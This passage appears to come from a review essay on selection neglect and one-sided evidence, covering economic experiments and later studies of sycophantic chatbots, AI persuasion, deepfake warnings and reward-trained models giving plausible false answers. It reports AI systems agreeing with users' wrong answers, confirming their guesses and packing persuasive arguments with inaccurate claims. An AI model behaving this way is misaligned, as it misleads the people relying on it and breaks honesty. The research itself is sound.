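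A one-sided case should persuade people too much when it is reasonably strong and coherent, the dispute is close, and nothing prompts them to think about the other side. In the drug-store case, which is typical, each side has a sensible argument that would satisfy someone who hadn't heard a reply. A weak case should backfire when listeners know the speaker wants to persuade them, believe the speaker had better material available, and can tell the argument is poor. Even when no one is trying to persuade them, a weak case may backfire by distracting them from better reasons.

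Weak arguments can also hurt a case when they are presented alongside a strong one. *The paradox of argument strength* describes experiments in which people read three weak arguments, one strong argument, or all four together. In one experiment, the weak arguments strengthened the case. In the next, where the gap in strength was larger, people seemed to average the arguments, so the weak ones diluted the case. An advocate with time to fill may therefore do better to stop than to add weak arguments.

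In one of the six written cases, the defendant's arguments may have backfired. Students who had read only the background predicted 8.3 votes for the plaintiff, while students who had also read the defendant's arguments predicted 10.9. Perhaps those arguments were so poor that they helped the plaintiff. But with twelve such comparisons, one reversal could easily be chance, and Brenner and colleagues don't report how persuasive each argument was. Repeating their experiment with deliberately weak and strong versions of the same argument would show how weak an argument has to be to backfire, and whether rating the missing side first changes that threshold.

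## Experiments with money at stake in which the evidence is selected

Nobody can calculate exactly how many jury votes a person should predict for a plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's case. Economists avoid this problem by using numbers instead of arguments. They draw the numbers at random, have a computer hide some, and pay people for accurate estimates. If participants also know the rule for hiding numbers, the best estimate can be calculated, as it could for the lawyer with ten facts.

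### Six numbers, some of them hidden

In the main experiment of *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. It showed numbers from the other side only if fewer than three remained on the guessed side, and then just enough to make three. Participants could start only after correctly answering questions about this rule.

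In one round, a participant's first number was 150. After guessing "above 100", the participant saw 110, 150 and 110, and two numbers stayed hidden. The computer would have shown any number above 100, so each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would have said 130. The hidden numbers were 50 and 90, so the true average was 110. An estimate could earn €18 minus 20 cents times the square of the error, so an answer of 130 would have earned nothing.

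The 74 people who played this version gave an average estimate of 119.4 in that round, almost halfway between the two answers. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden one. They had the same information without having to infer any of it, and they averaged 109.8. Their accuracy shows that the arithmetic wasn't the difficulty.

Enke measures neglect with a number, χ, defined by

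estimate = (1 − χ) × best estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

χ measures how much people neglect the hidden numbers, from 0 for full correction to 1 for full neglect. Over eight rounds, people who had to infer those numbers averaged 0.49. Their estimates earned an expected €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group. People therefore neglected hidden evidence even with money at stake, but without an unpaid group, the experiment can't show whether payment reduces this neglect.

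### Two groups behind the average

Hardly anybody consistently corrected halfway, even though the average χ was about one-half. Enke pooled 224 people from three versions of the experiment and gave each the value of χ that fitted the largest number of their answers. He places 60% at full correction or full neglect. About a third of the 224 corrected more or less fully, and 51 people, or 23%, ignored the hidden numbers.

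The split looks even sharper among the 53% of participants whose answers fitted their assigned value in at least three of the eight rounds. Of these, 87% were at one of the two extremes. But fitting in three rounds out of eight is weak evidence of consistency. People also gave multiples of ten 69% of the time, and the answers for full correction and full neglect were usually round numbers, so rounding may have put some people at the extremes by accident. The less consistent participants had an average χ of 0.35, so they weren't simply making random errors around the right answer.

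Feedback didn't help. In one version, participants first made six estimates, and after each one they learned the true average and their earnings. They then neglected the hidden numbers as much as other participants did.

### Whether the hidden numbers come to mind

People might leave out the hidden numbers because they never think of them, or because they think of them but don't know how to adjust for them. Nearly 80% of those asked could correctly give the average of numbers known to be above 100, or known to be below it, so most had the knowledge they needed. Enke ran several more versions of the experiment to separate the two explanations.

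In one version of the experiment, the computer showed four of eight numbers at random instead of filtering them. Each hidden number was worth 100 on average, so if the four visible numbers averaged 120, the best estimate of the overall average was 110. Many people still gave the average of the numbers they could see, and the pattern of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from the one found when the numbers were filtered. They can't have been misunderstanding a biased selection rule, because there was none. Some of what looks like selection neglect therefore seems to be a broader habit of leaving out whatever isn't in view.

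Other versions made the sums harder without making the hidden numbers harder to infer. In the simple version, every number was 70 or 130. In the complex version, half of the possible numbers were 70 and the rest were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In both versions, anyone who had guessed "above 100" could be sure that a hidden number was 70. In one round, people in the simple version saw 130 four times, while people in the complex version saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. The best estimates were almost the same, at 110 and 109.3.

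Average neglect was only 0.13 in the simple version, and the median answer showed none. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version, even though people spent longer on it. Drawing two numbers instead of six from the complex set also reduced neglect by a similar amount. People who are busy adding up awkward numbers seem less likely to ask what is missing. The cognitive load here comes from the task itself, not from a second task.

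Enke added a hint, both in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers the computer wasn't showing. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30. Most people who ignored the hidden numbers could apparently allow for them once they thought of them. Because average neglect was still 0.30, some people seem to have found the correction itself difficult too.

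### When people don't know the rule

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about how the evidence was selected. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls. Either 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed every red ball but, on average, only one in ten blue balls. Participants guessed how many red balls the urn contained, and could win €10 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was right.

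This filter strongly distorts the sample. Five draws from an urn with 40 red balls give an average of two red and three blue balls, but the participant sees an average of two red balls and only 0.3 blue ones. About 87% of the visible balls are therefore red. Even when the urn has only 10 red balls, 53% of the visible balls are red.

Each of the three groups had 62 students. One group knew the exact rule, another knew only that the computer hid some of the draws, and the third did not know that it hid any.

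| What participants knew | Guessed 60 red balls | Average guess in the last round | Won the €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 36.6 | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 51.0 | 46.8% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 49.8 | 38.7% |

A third of urns should contain 60 red balls, and the average urn should contain 36.7. Compared with these figures, the group that knew the rule showed no sign overall of neglecting the selection. The other two groups guessed much too high, and a warning that some draws were hidden made no significant difference.

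The result for the informed group seems to conflict with Enke's, because his participants also knew the rule, but the correction was probably easier here. Someone who sees two red balls, and knows that the computer draws five and shows every red one, can conclude that the other three were blue. Participants also had only three possible answers, so a small error in reasoning often didn't change their guess. The finding fits the simple version of Enke's experiment, where the median answer showed no neglect either.

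According to López-Pérez and colleagues, people who don't know the rule reason correctly from the assumption that what they see is all there is. But the evidence soon made that assumption hard to defend. Over ten rounds, participants would see about 20 red and 3 blue balls from an urn with 40 red balls. Even if the urn contained 60 red balls, the largest number possible, a fair sample of 23 would be at least that lopsided only about 5 times in 1,000. These participants should have become suspicious, but they grew more confident in their guesses over the rounds and were about as confident as the people who knew the rule.

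Training in statistics made no systematic difference. Each group took part in a single, separate session, so something particular to a session could have affected the comparison.

### Learning from projects that went ahead

Outside the laboratory, other people's choices often determine which evidence someone sees. Someone thinking of opening a restaurant can visit restaurants that opened, but not the ones that people considered and decided not to open. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) studies this problem with an investment game.

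Each project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. An investor sees only one die before deciding. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so investing is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 1/3.40, or 29.4%. The chance is 28% if the visible die shows an 8 and 36% if it shows a 9, so the investor should invest only after seeing a 9 or a 10.

Investors also see the results of past projects, but only those that others invested in after looking at a different die. Suppose the others invest whenever their die shows 6 or more. An investor who sees a 6 has a 15% chance of success, because the other two dice must add up to at least 16. But among past projects with the same 6 that went ahead, 30% succeeded, because the other investor's die always showed 6 or more. An investor who assumes that the new project has the same 30% chance will expect to make money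 and invest, although the true chance is half that.

The game had 192 participants in Berlin, who all knew how the dice decided success. In the last five rounds, people who saw the results of every past project, including those that nobody invested in, chose to invest for 28% of the possible die values, compared with 36% among people who saw only the projects that went ahead. Even the group that saw every result invested more than the ideal 20%, so some over-investment had another cause, but the difference between the groups came from what they could see.

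The bias grew when people learned from a better-informed investor. Barron and colleagues replaced one member of some groups with a computer that knew all three dice and invested only in successes. The human players then saw an even more impressive record, and their investment rate rose to 42%, though they knew how the computer chose. The bias disappeared when everyone in a group looked at the same die. In those groups, past projects with a 9 had gone ahead because of the 9, with no selection on the other two dice, so the record accurately showed how projects with a 9 turn out.

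A second, online experiment measured how many individuals made the mistake. For each die value, participants decided once whether to invest. They made the same decisions for two lotteries with stated odds, one using the true chances of success and the other using the misleading success rates from past projects. Of the 202 people in the main version, 47% invested exactly as they did in the lottery with the misleading odds, while only 3% invested exactly as they did in the lottery with the true odds. Another 25% invested more than they did with the misleading odds.

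A much smaller share of people corrected fully than in Enke's experiment, probably because the right answer is much harder to work out. Some of the people who matched the misleading odds may have misjudged the dice without relying on the record, since participants over-invested even when they saw no past projects. Barron and colleagues therefore lowered the total needed for success to 17, which brought people who saw no record closer to the correct choices. Among those who saw the record, 48% still matched the misleading odds exactly and 6% matched the true ones.

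Using two dice instead of three reduced the neglect, but leading questions about the problem and a table that drew attention to the missing projects did not. Enke's hint, by contrast, worked well. Once his participants remembered the hidden numbers, they could put in 70 for each, whereas people who remembered the abandoned projects would still have to work out how likely three dice are to reach 22.

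### What silence should mean

Unlike a computer that hides numbers, a seller or a lawyer has an interest in what people conclude. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding evidence can, in principle, fail because people know about this interest. Suppose a sender knows a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants a receiver to guess as high as possible. The sender can show the number or say nothing, but cannot lie.

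A sender with a 5 always gains by showing it. A silent sender must then have 4 or less, which is 2.5 on average, so a sender with a 4 does better to show it too. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so a sender with a 3 also shows it. Only 1 and 2 remain, which average 1.5, so a sender with a 2 shows it as well. Only the 1 is left, and a receiver who is shown nothing should guess 1. Economists call this unravelling.

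It depends on two conditions that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) sets out: showing the number must cost nothing, and the receiver must know that the sender has it. If showing it cost the equivalent of 0.6 of a point, for example, a sender with a 2 would not pay that to raise the guess from 1.5 to 2, so silence would mean 1 or 2.

The second condition matters more for ordinary arguments, because a silent speaker may not know the answer. Suppose five out of ten senders don't know their number, and the other five hold the numbers 1 to 5. If the senders with 1 and 2 keep quiet, seven of the ten are silent. The five unknown numbers average 3, so the seven silent senders' numbers average (15 + 1 + 2)/7, or about 2.6. The sender with a 3 should still speak, but the sender with a 2 is now better off silent. A receiver who guessed 1 for a silent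 sender would be far too suspicious.

### Receivers who trust silence too much, or too little

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders showed good information and withheld bad information, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Receivers' stated beliefs closely matched their guesses in the game, so the guesses seem to reflect what they really thought. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended on those predictions.

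Feedback may have helped more here than in Enke's experiment because participants could see their mistake directly when they learned what a silent sender was hiding. Enke's participants learned only the true average of six numbers, which could differ from even the best estimate by chance.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, report that in earlier experiments with a single piece of information, senders often withheld bad news and receivers remained too optimistic about it. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann report that unravelling is usually incomplete, and that senders with the worst information aren't the only ones who keep quiet. They suggest that people may reason through only a few steps. In the game with numbers from 1 to 5, a receiver who works out that senders with a 5 or a 4 will reveal it, but reasons no further, will guess 2 when a sender stays silent.

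Such receivers may not be gullible. The theory predicts a guess of 1, the lowest possible number, so any mistake or doubt can only push the guess too high. The prediction also assumes that senders reason perfectly. If senders with a 2 or a 3 sometimes keep quiet, guessing above 1 is sensible, and it is fairer to compare receivers' guesses with the average number that silent senders hold.

An experiment can detect guesses that are too low as well as too high if the right guess isn't at the bottom of the scale. Avoyan and Onuchic had groups of senders decide together whether to disclose a result that affected members differently. When a group stayed silent, receivers were generally more suspicious of members with more power over the decision, which is reasonable because a member with little power may have wanted to disclose the result but lost the vote. However, receivers were sometimes less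 suspicious than the theory predicted and sometimes more.

Outside information can also change what receivers infer when a sender discloses nothing. Chen and Jin's *When Public Signals Backfire* reports a laboratory experiment in which receivers got a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers guessed higher after silence, as the researchers' model predicts. The signal could leave receivers less informed than they would have been without it. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, because it was good enough to influence receivers but too poor to make up for what the sender withheld.

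### From urns to arguments

People who hear only one side of a legal dispute lack much of the information that helps participants in these games. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were hidden and what each was worth on average, so they could substitute a value such as 70 for each one. A listener has to imagine what the other side would say and judge how convincing it would be. That may be closer to the three-dice problem, where prompts failed, than to Enke's task.

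Listeners outside the games also have advantages that the players lack. They may know something about the subject or have heard similar disputes before, and they know that lawyers want to win. But the disclosure experiments suggest that knowing a speaker's motive isn't enough, since many receivers trusted senders who stayed silent even though they knew the sender gained from a high guess.

Barron and colleagues cite a study by Koehler and Mercer (2009) of investment companies that advertise only their best-performing funds. Both experienced and novice investors failed to allow for this selection, even though the material was familiar and the companies' motive was obvious.

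The best evidence that the same habit operates in both settings is that prompts reduce it in both. The gap in students' predictions of jury votes narrowed when they first rated the side they had not heard, and Enke's hint reduced the neglect of hidden numbers.

If arguments also divide people into those who correct for missing evidence and those who don't, a jury might benefit from a few members who ask what the other side would say. In an earlier version of his experiment, Enke showed people the estimates of two others who had done the same task and let them revise their own. Most didn't change their estimates, but they saw only the others' numbers, whereas a juror can explain to the rest what evidence is missing.

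## How people treat unverified claims made by AI systems

In Enke's experiment, the computer favoured numbers on the side that each participant had guessed. Chatbots can filter evidence in a similar way because their answers tend to agree with what the user has typed, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues on seven families of models. When a user stated a wrong answer as an opinion, the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average.

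### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths ask how a sycophantic chatbot affects a user who follows Bayes' theorem perfectly but doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its examples. The user sees some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and draw its next example from the world as it is. With enough of these examples, the user would find the truth, if it is among the hypotheses they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true.

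Suppose a user wants to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, and considers a narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", and a broad one, "any even numbers". After seeing 2-4-6, the user gives the narrow rule a probability of 80%. The broad rule is correct, and one in ten of the sequences it generates go up by two. A sequence such as 8-10-12 is then ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one.

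Among 1,000 of these users, 800 would name the narrow rule and 200 the broad one, in line with their confidence. The chatbot gives each user a sequence that fits the rule they named. The 800 see numbers going up by two, so their odds on the narrow rule move from 4:1 to 40:1, and they become 98% confident in a rule that is wrong. Of the other 200, 20 happen to see such a sequence and also reach 98%, while 180 see one that rules out the narrow rule. Average confidence in the narrow rule is still 820 × (40/41) / 1,000 = 0.80, but 820 users are now more confident in the wrong rule. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses and drawn its sequences from the broad rule, 900 of the 1,000 would have found out that the narrow rule was wrong.

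The unchanged average depends on users naming each rule in proportion to their confidence in it. If everyone named the rule they thought more likely, all 1,000 would end up 98% confident in the wrong rule. Users who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would not change their minds, because it would have produced a fitting sequence whether or not they were right.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. Everyone began with the sequence 2-4-6, and the real rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences, and its instructions for choosing them differed between groups.

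| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

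The ordinary chatbot, with no special instructions, had much the same effect as the one designed to confirm people's guesses. The comparison between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences was not planned, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. The planned comparison between confirming and contradicting sequences was less clear, because chance could easily explain the difference in how many people found the rule. More people dropped out of the group with random sequences (16% gave no final rating, against 2% in the confirming group), but not enough to account for such large differences.

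The rises in confidence were small for a 100-point scale. More importantly, people using the ordinary chatbot never saw the examples that made others doubt themselves. They were probably in the same position as the people in the urn experiment who didn't know the computer was hiding draws, so their errors don't show that people would ignore a filter they knew about.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

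An obvious remedy is to tell users about the bias. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third said this and also that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

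A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect. Two explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings had no detectable effect on how much people thought they had been in the right, or on their willingness to apologise and make amends.

The warnings may still have had an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth caring about. The two explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, and the 95% confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to make amends, the interval extends to an improvement of 0.17 with the shorter warning but only 0.09 with the longer one. The data therefore rule out a meaningful benefit only for the longer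 warning's effect on willingness to make amends. The 0.09 drop in people's belief that they were in the right is also close to the statistically significant drop of 0.11 in how objective the chatbot seemed, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the warnings changed people's view of the chatbot much more than their view of themselves.

The result is also limited as evidence about unverified claims because it concerns personal quarrels. People can't look up whether they owe a friend an apology, and they may reasonably trust their own knowledge of a quarrel over a banner.

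In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one. Those who read the one-sided article agreed more with statements favouring the theory, and it made no significant difference whether the byline named ChatGPT or a person.

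ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, placed after the article, did not detectably reduce the article's influence on readers. Most of them probably knew this already, so the notice should not have changed their minds. A longer passage, placed before the article, explained how AI systems pick up biases and invent facts. Readers who saw it trusted AI-generated information less in general, but surprisingly, the article influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. They may have failed to apply what they had just learned. Or they may have thought the arguments were good regardless of who wrote them, which is more defensible for an argument than for a bare claim.

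The second experiment, with 620 people, makes that defence harder to sustain, because the new article relied on invented experts and statistics. A correction after the article reduced its influence by 0.36 standard deviations but did not remove it. A longer version of the passage about AI reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Only readers who got both showed no detectable influence. In the correction, people read that the evidence was largely incorrect, but they also read common criticisms of the theory. Some may have changed their minds because they heard the other side rather than because they discounted the false evidence.

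*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A correction later came from Drew, a second chatbot called Dr Kerry, or a webpage. Belief in the claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three sources. People trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other groups).

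Everyone in this experiment heard both the claim and a correction, so we can't tell whether the claim still influenced them. Sen and Lee also asked people directly how much they believed the claim, and that kind of question would have missed most of the influence in the warehouse-fire experiments.

### Videos that carry a warning

A deepfake is a video that uses AI to show someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Most research has focused on whether people can spot one, but Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied how deepfakes affect viewers who already know the videos are fake.

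In two of the experiments, an invented local official, John Carter, appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer appeared to confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Before watching, some viewers read a specific warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake, and others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Comparison groups saw a genuine video of Carter in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

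| Experiment | Words covered by noise | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (Carter) | 12% | – | – | 53% |
| Second (Carter) | 10% | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Third (influencer) | – | 88% | – | 56% |

The specific warning helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the video. Among viewers who said afterwards that they thought the video was fake, 54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments still judged the person guilty because of it.

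Some of these people may have been reasoning well, because the analysis counts anyone who answered "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the video is fake, and would otherwise think there is a 30% chance that Carter is guilty. A genuine confession would make his guilt almost certain, so the viewer should put the probability of guilt at about 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The viewer would then reasonably answer "maybe guilty", partly because of the video. This reasoning would not justify relying on the video if the viewer were sure it was fake.

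Clark and Lewandowsky also worry that viewers may have answered as if the question were about the plot of a story. Carter is a fictional character, and the deepfake is a fiction inside his story, where it was the main clue to what he had done. Viewers' written explanations gave no sign that they had answered this way, but the researchers say they can't rule it out.

The general warning made people less likely to think Carter guilty, but no more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered their ratings of his guilt when the video was genuine. A warning like this can make people less likely to believe falsehoods only by making them less likely to believe true things too, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using it.

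Those experiments had only 34 to 100 people in each group. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced the video's effect, but people who were warned still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. About half of the video's effect remained even when participants received both the warning and the negative introduction.

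The briefing named no other suspect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people held on to the accusation because without it they had no one to identify as the driver, much as readers of the warehouse story had no other explanation for the fire. But the warning described the content only as "likely to be false", so here too some belief in it could be reasonable.

### Claims in the form of a conversation

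These experiments varied what people knew about a source, but not how much attention they could give it. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, do discuss the Spinozan account. They point out that people who look up symptoms are often anxious or stressed, and so might never get as far as rejecting a false answer.

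In one experiment, 405 people rated the credibility of four short health texts in Polish on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the texts were false, including one claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The texts appeared as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post on a discussion forum.

| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
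| Conversation with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

People found false texts more credible in the ChatGPT format, and even more credible in the forum format, where the texts were supposedly written by humans. Conversation may make falsehoods more believable, whether the speaker is a human or an AI. The forum post also had a username that suggested expertise in health, which could explain why that format increased credibility more.

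The average rating for false texts was below the neutral midpoint of 3 in every format, so people were not simply accepting what they read. Participants had no second task, so the experiment doesn't test the Spinozan account. A proper test would repeat the interruption experiments with a chatbot's claims.

### Persuasion by sheer quantity

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots can change people's political views. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with AI models that argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

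The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In a follow-up to an experiment with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

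The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.99.

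Researchers used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by AI systems in conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive set-ups produced an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. The average set-up produced 5.6, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

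The falsehoods were not necessarily what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues think they were a by-product of producing so many claims. When they told one model to use invented information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A stronger piece of evidence is that, among set-ups with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. People seem to have responded about equally to true and false claims, which would mean that they either couldn't tell them apart or weren't trying to.

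Later experiments give stronger evidence that quantity matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions and how many points further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | Lead of the AI models |
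|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. This was an experimental change rather than a correlation, but it altered length and speed together, so either could be responsible. The AI's advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more), as one would expect if knowledge helps people resist a stream of claims.

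People should be wary of being persuaded by the number of claims an AI system makes. A model that can produce 20 claims for one side of an issue could presumably produce 20 for the other, so the length of the list is not evidence for either side, although individual facts on it may be. Neither set of experiments shows how much people should have changed their opinions, because a political opinion can't be checked against a correct answer and the comparison groups heard no case at all. To tell whether people changed their opinions too much, the researchers would also need a group that heard both sides, like the students who read both lawyers' arguments about the arrest in the drug store.

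### When the chatbot is right

Being persuaded by good arguments isn't a mistake, and a chatbot's ability to persuade can also lead people away from false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot answered their reasons. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. When the chatbot had to persuade people without counterevidence, the effect disappeared. So people who believe conspiracy theories do respond to facts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely defend what they want to believe. It also means that whether a chatbot corrects or misleads people depends heavily on whether its facts are accurate.

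Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to recognise false news on their own. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, discussed some of them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones without help. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start.

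The decline may reflect a loss of skill, but it could also reflect boredom or harder items, since everyone in the study used the chatbot. The researchers had also removed in advance the six news items that the chatbot got wrong, so simply adopting its verdict was a very good policy. The study can show that participants came to depend on the chatbot, but not that they would have believed it when it was wrong.

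In a larger experiment, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. One group received no correction. The others received links to evidence, a written explanation, or a conversation in which a chatbot asked them about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving a verdict. The conversation improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later the improvement had disappeared, and the chatbot group's ability had declined relative to that of people who had received no correction, mainly in India and Singapore.

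Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people trust the verdict without learning how to reach it. They cite another experiment, with 894 people in the United States and India, in which some got political information from a chatbot and others read the same content as a list. The chatbot users felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but were worse at recognising misinformation.

### Evidence from everyday use

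In these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to take part. Outside the laboratory, people ask their own questions, can stop at any time, and can look things up. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would voluntarily sit through a long political argument full of facts. Their 2026 fundraising experiment comes closer to ordinary life because people donated real money. AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but giving to charity after a good appeal doesn't show that anyone believed something false.

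Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of experiments, but they make it harder to infer what people accept. If few people open the sources behind an AI summary, most are not checking it at that moment, but they may still doubt it, already know the answer or not care much. Comparing accurate summaries with inaccurate ones would be more informative, since people who can sense an error should open the sources more often when there is one. In surveys about checking, people tend to report the habits they approve of. Conversation logs can show whether a user challenged an answer, but not what the user did after closing the window.

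Court filings that cite cases invented by a chatbot are better evidence of acceptance, because a lawyer who files such a document has acted on the claim. But a count of these filings can't show how common the mistake is without the number of lawyers who used a chatbot and checked the citations. The count could also rise because more lawyers use chatbots, or because judges and opponents have started looking for the errors.

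Whether it is reasonable to skip checking a claim depends on how often such claims are false and how much harm a mistake does. In the political conversations of 2025, 19% of the claims were inaccurate, but those models were told to persuade, so the figure may not apply to ordinary questions. A lawyer has much more to lose than most users. If looking up a case takes five minutes, and citing one that doesn't exist does damage equivalent to 100 hours of work, checking is worthwhile when at least one citation in 1,200 is invented.

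## Experiments with one AI advocate and with two

A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but many answers are much harder to check. The person who needs the answer may lack the time, the expertise or access to the source. AI safety researchers worry about this partly because companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, a model can learn to give answers that sound right but are false.

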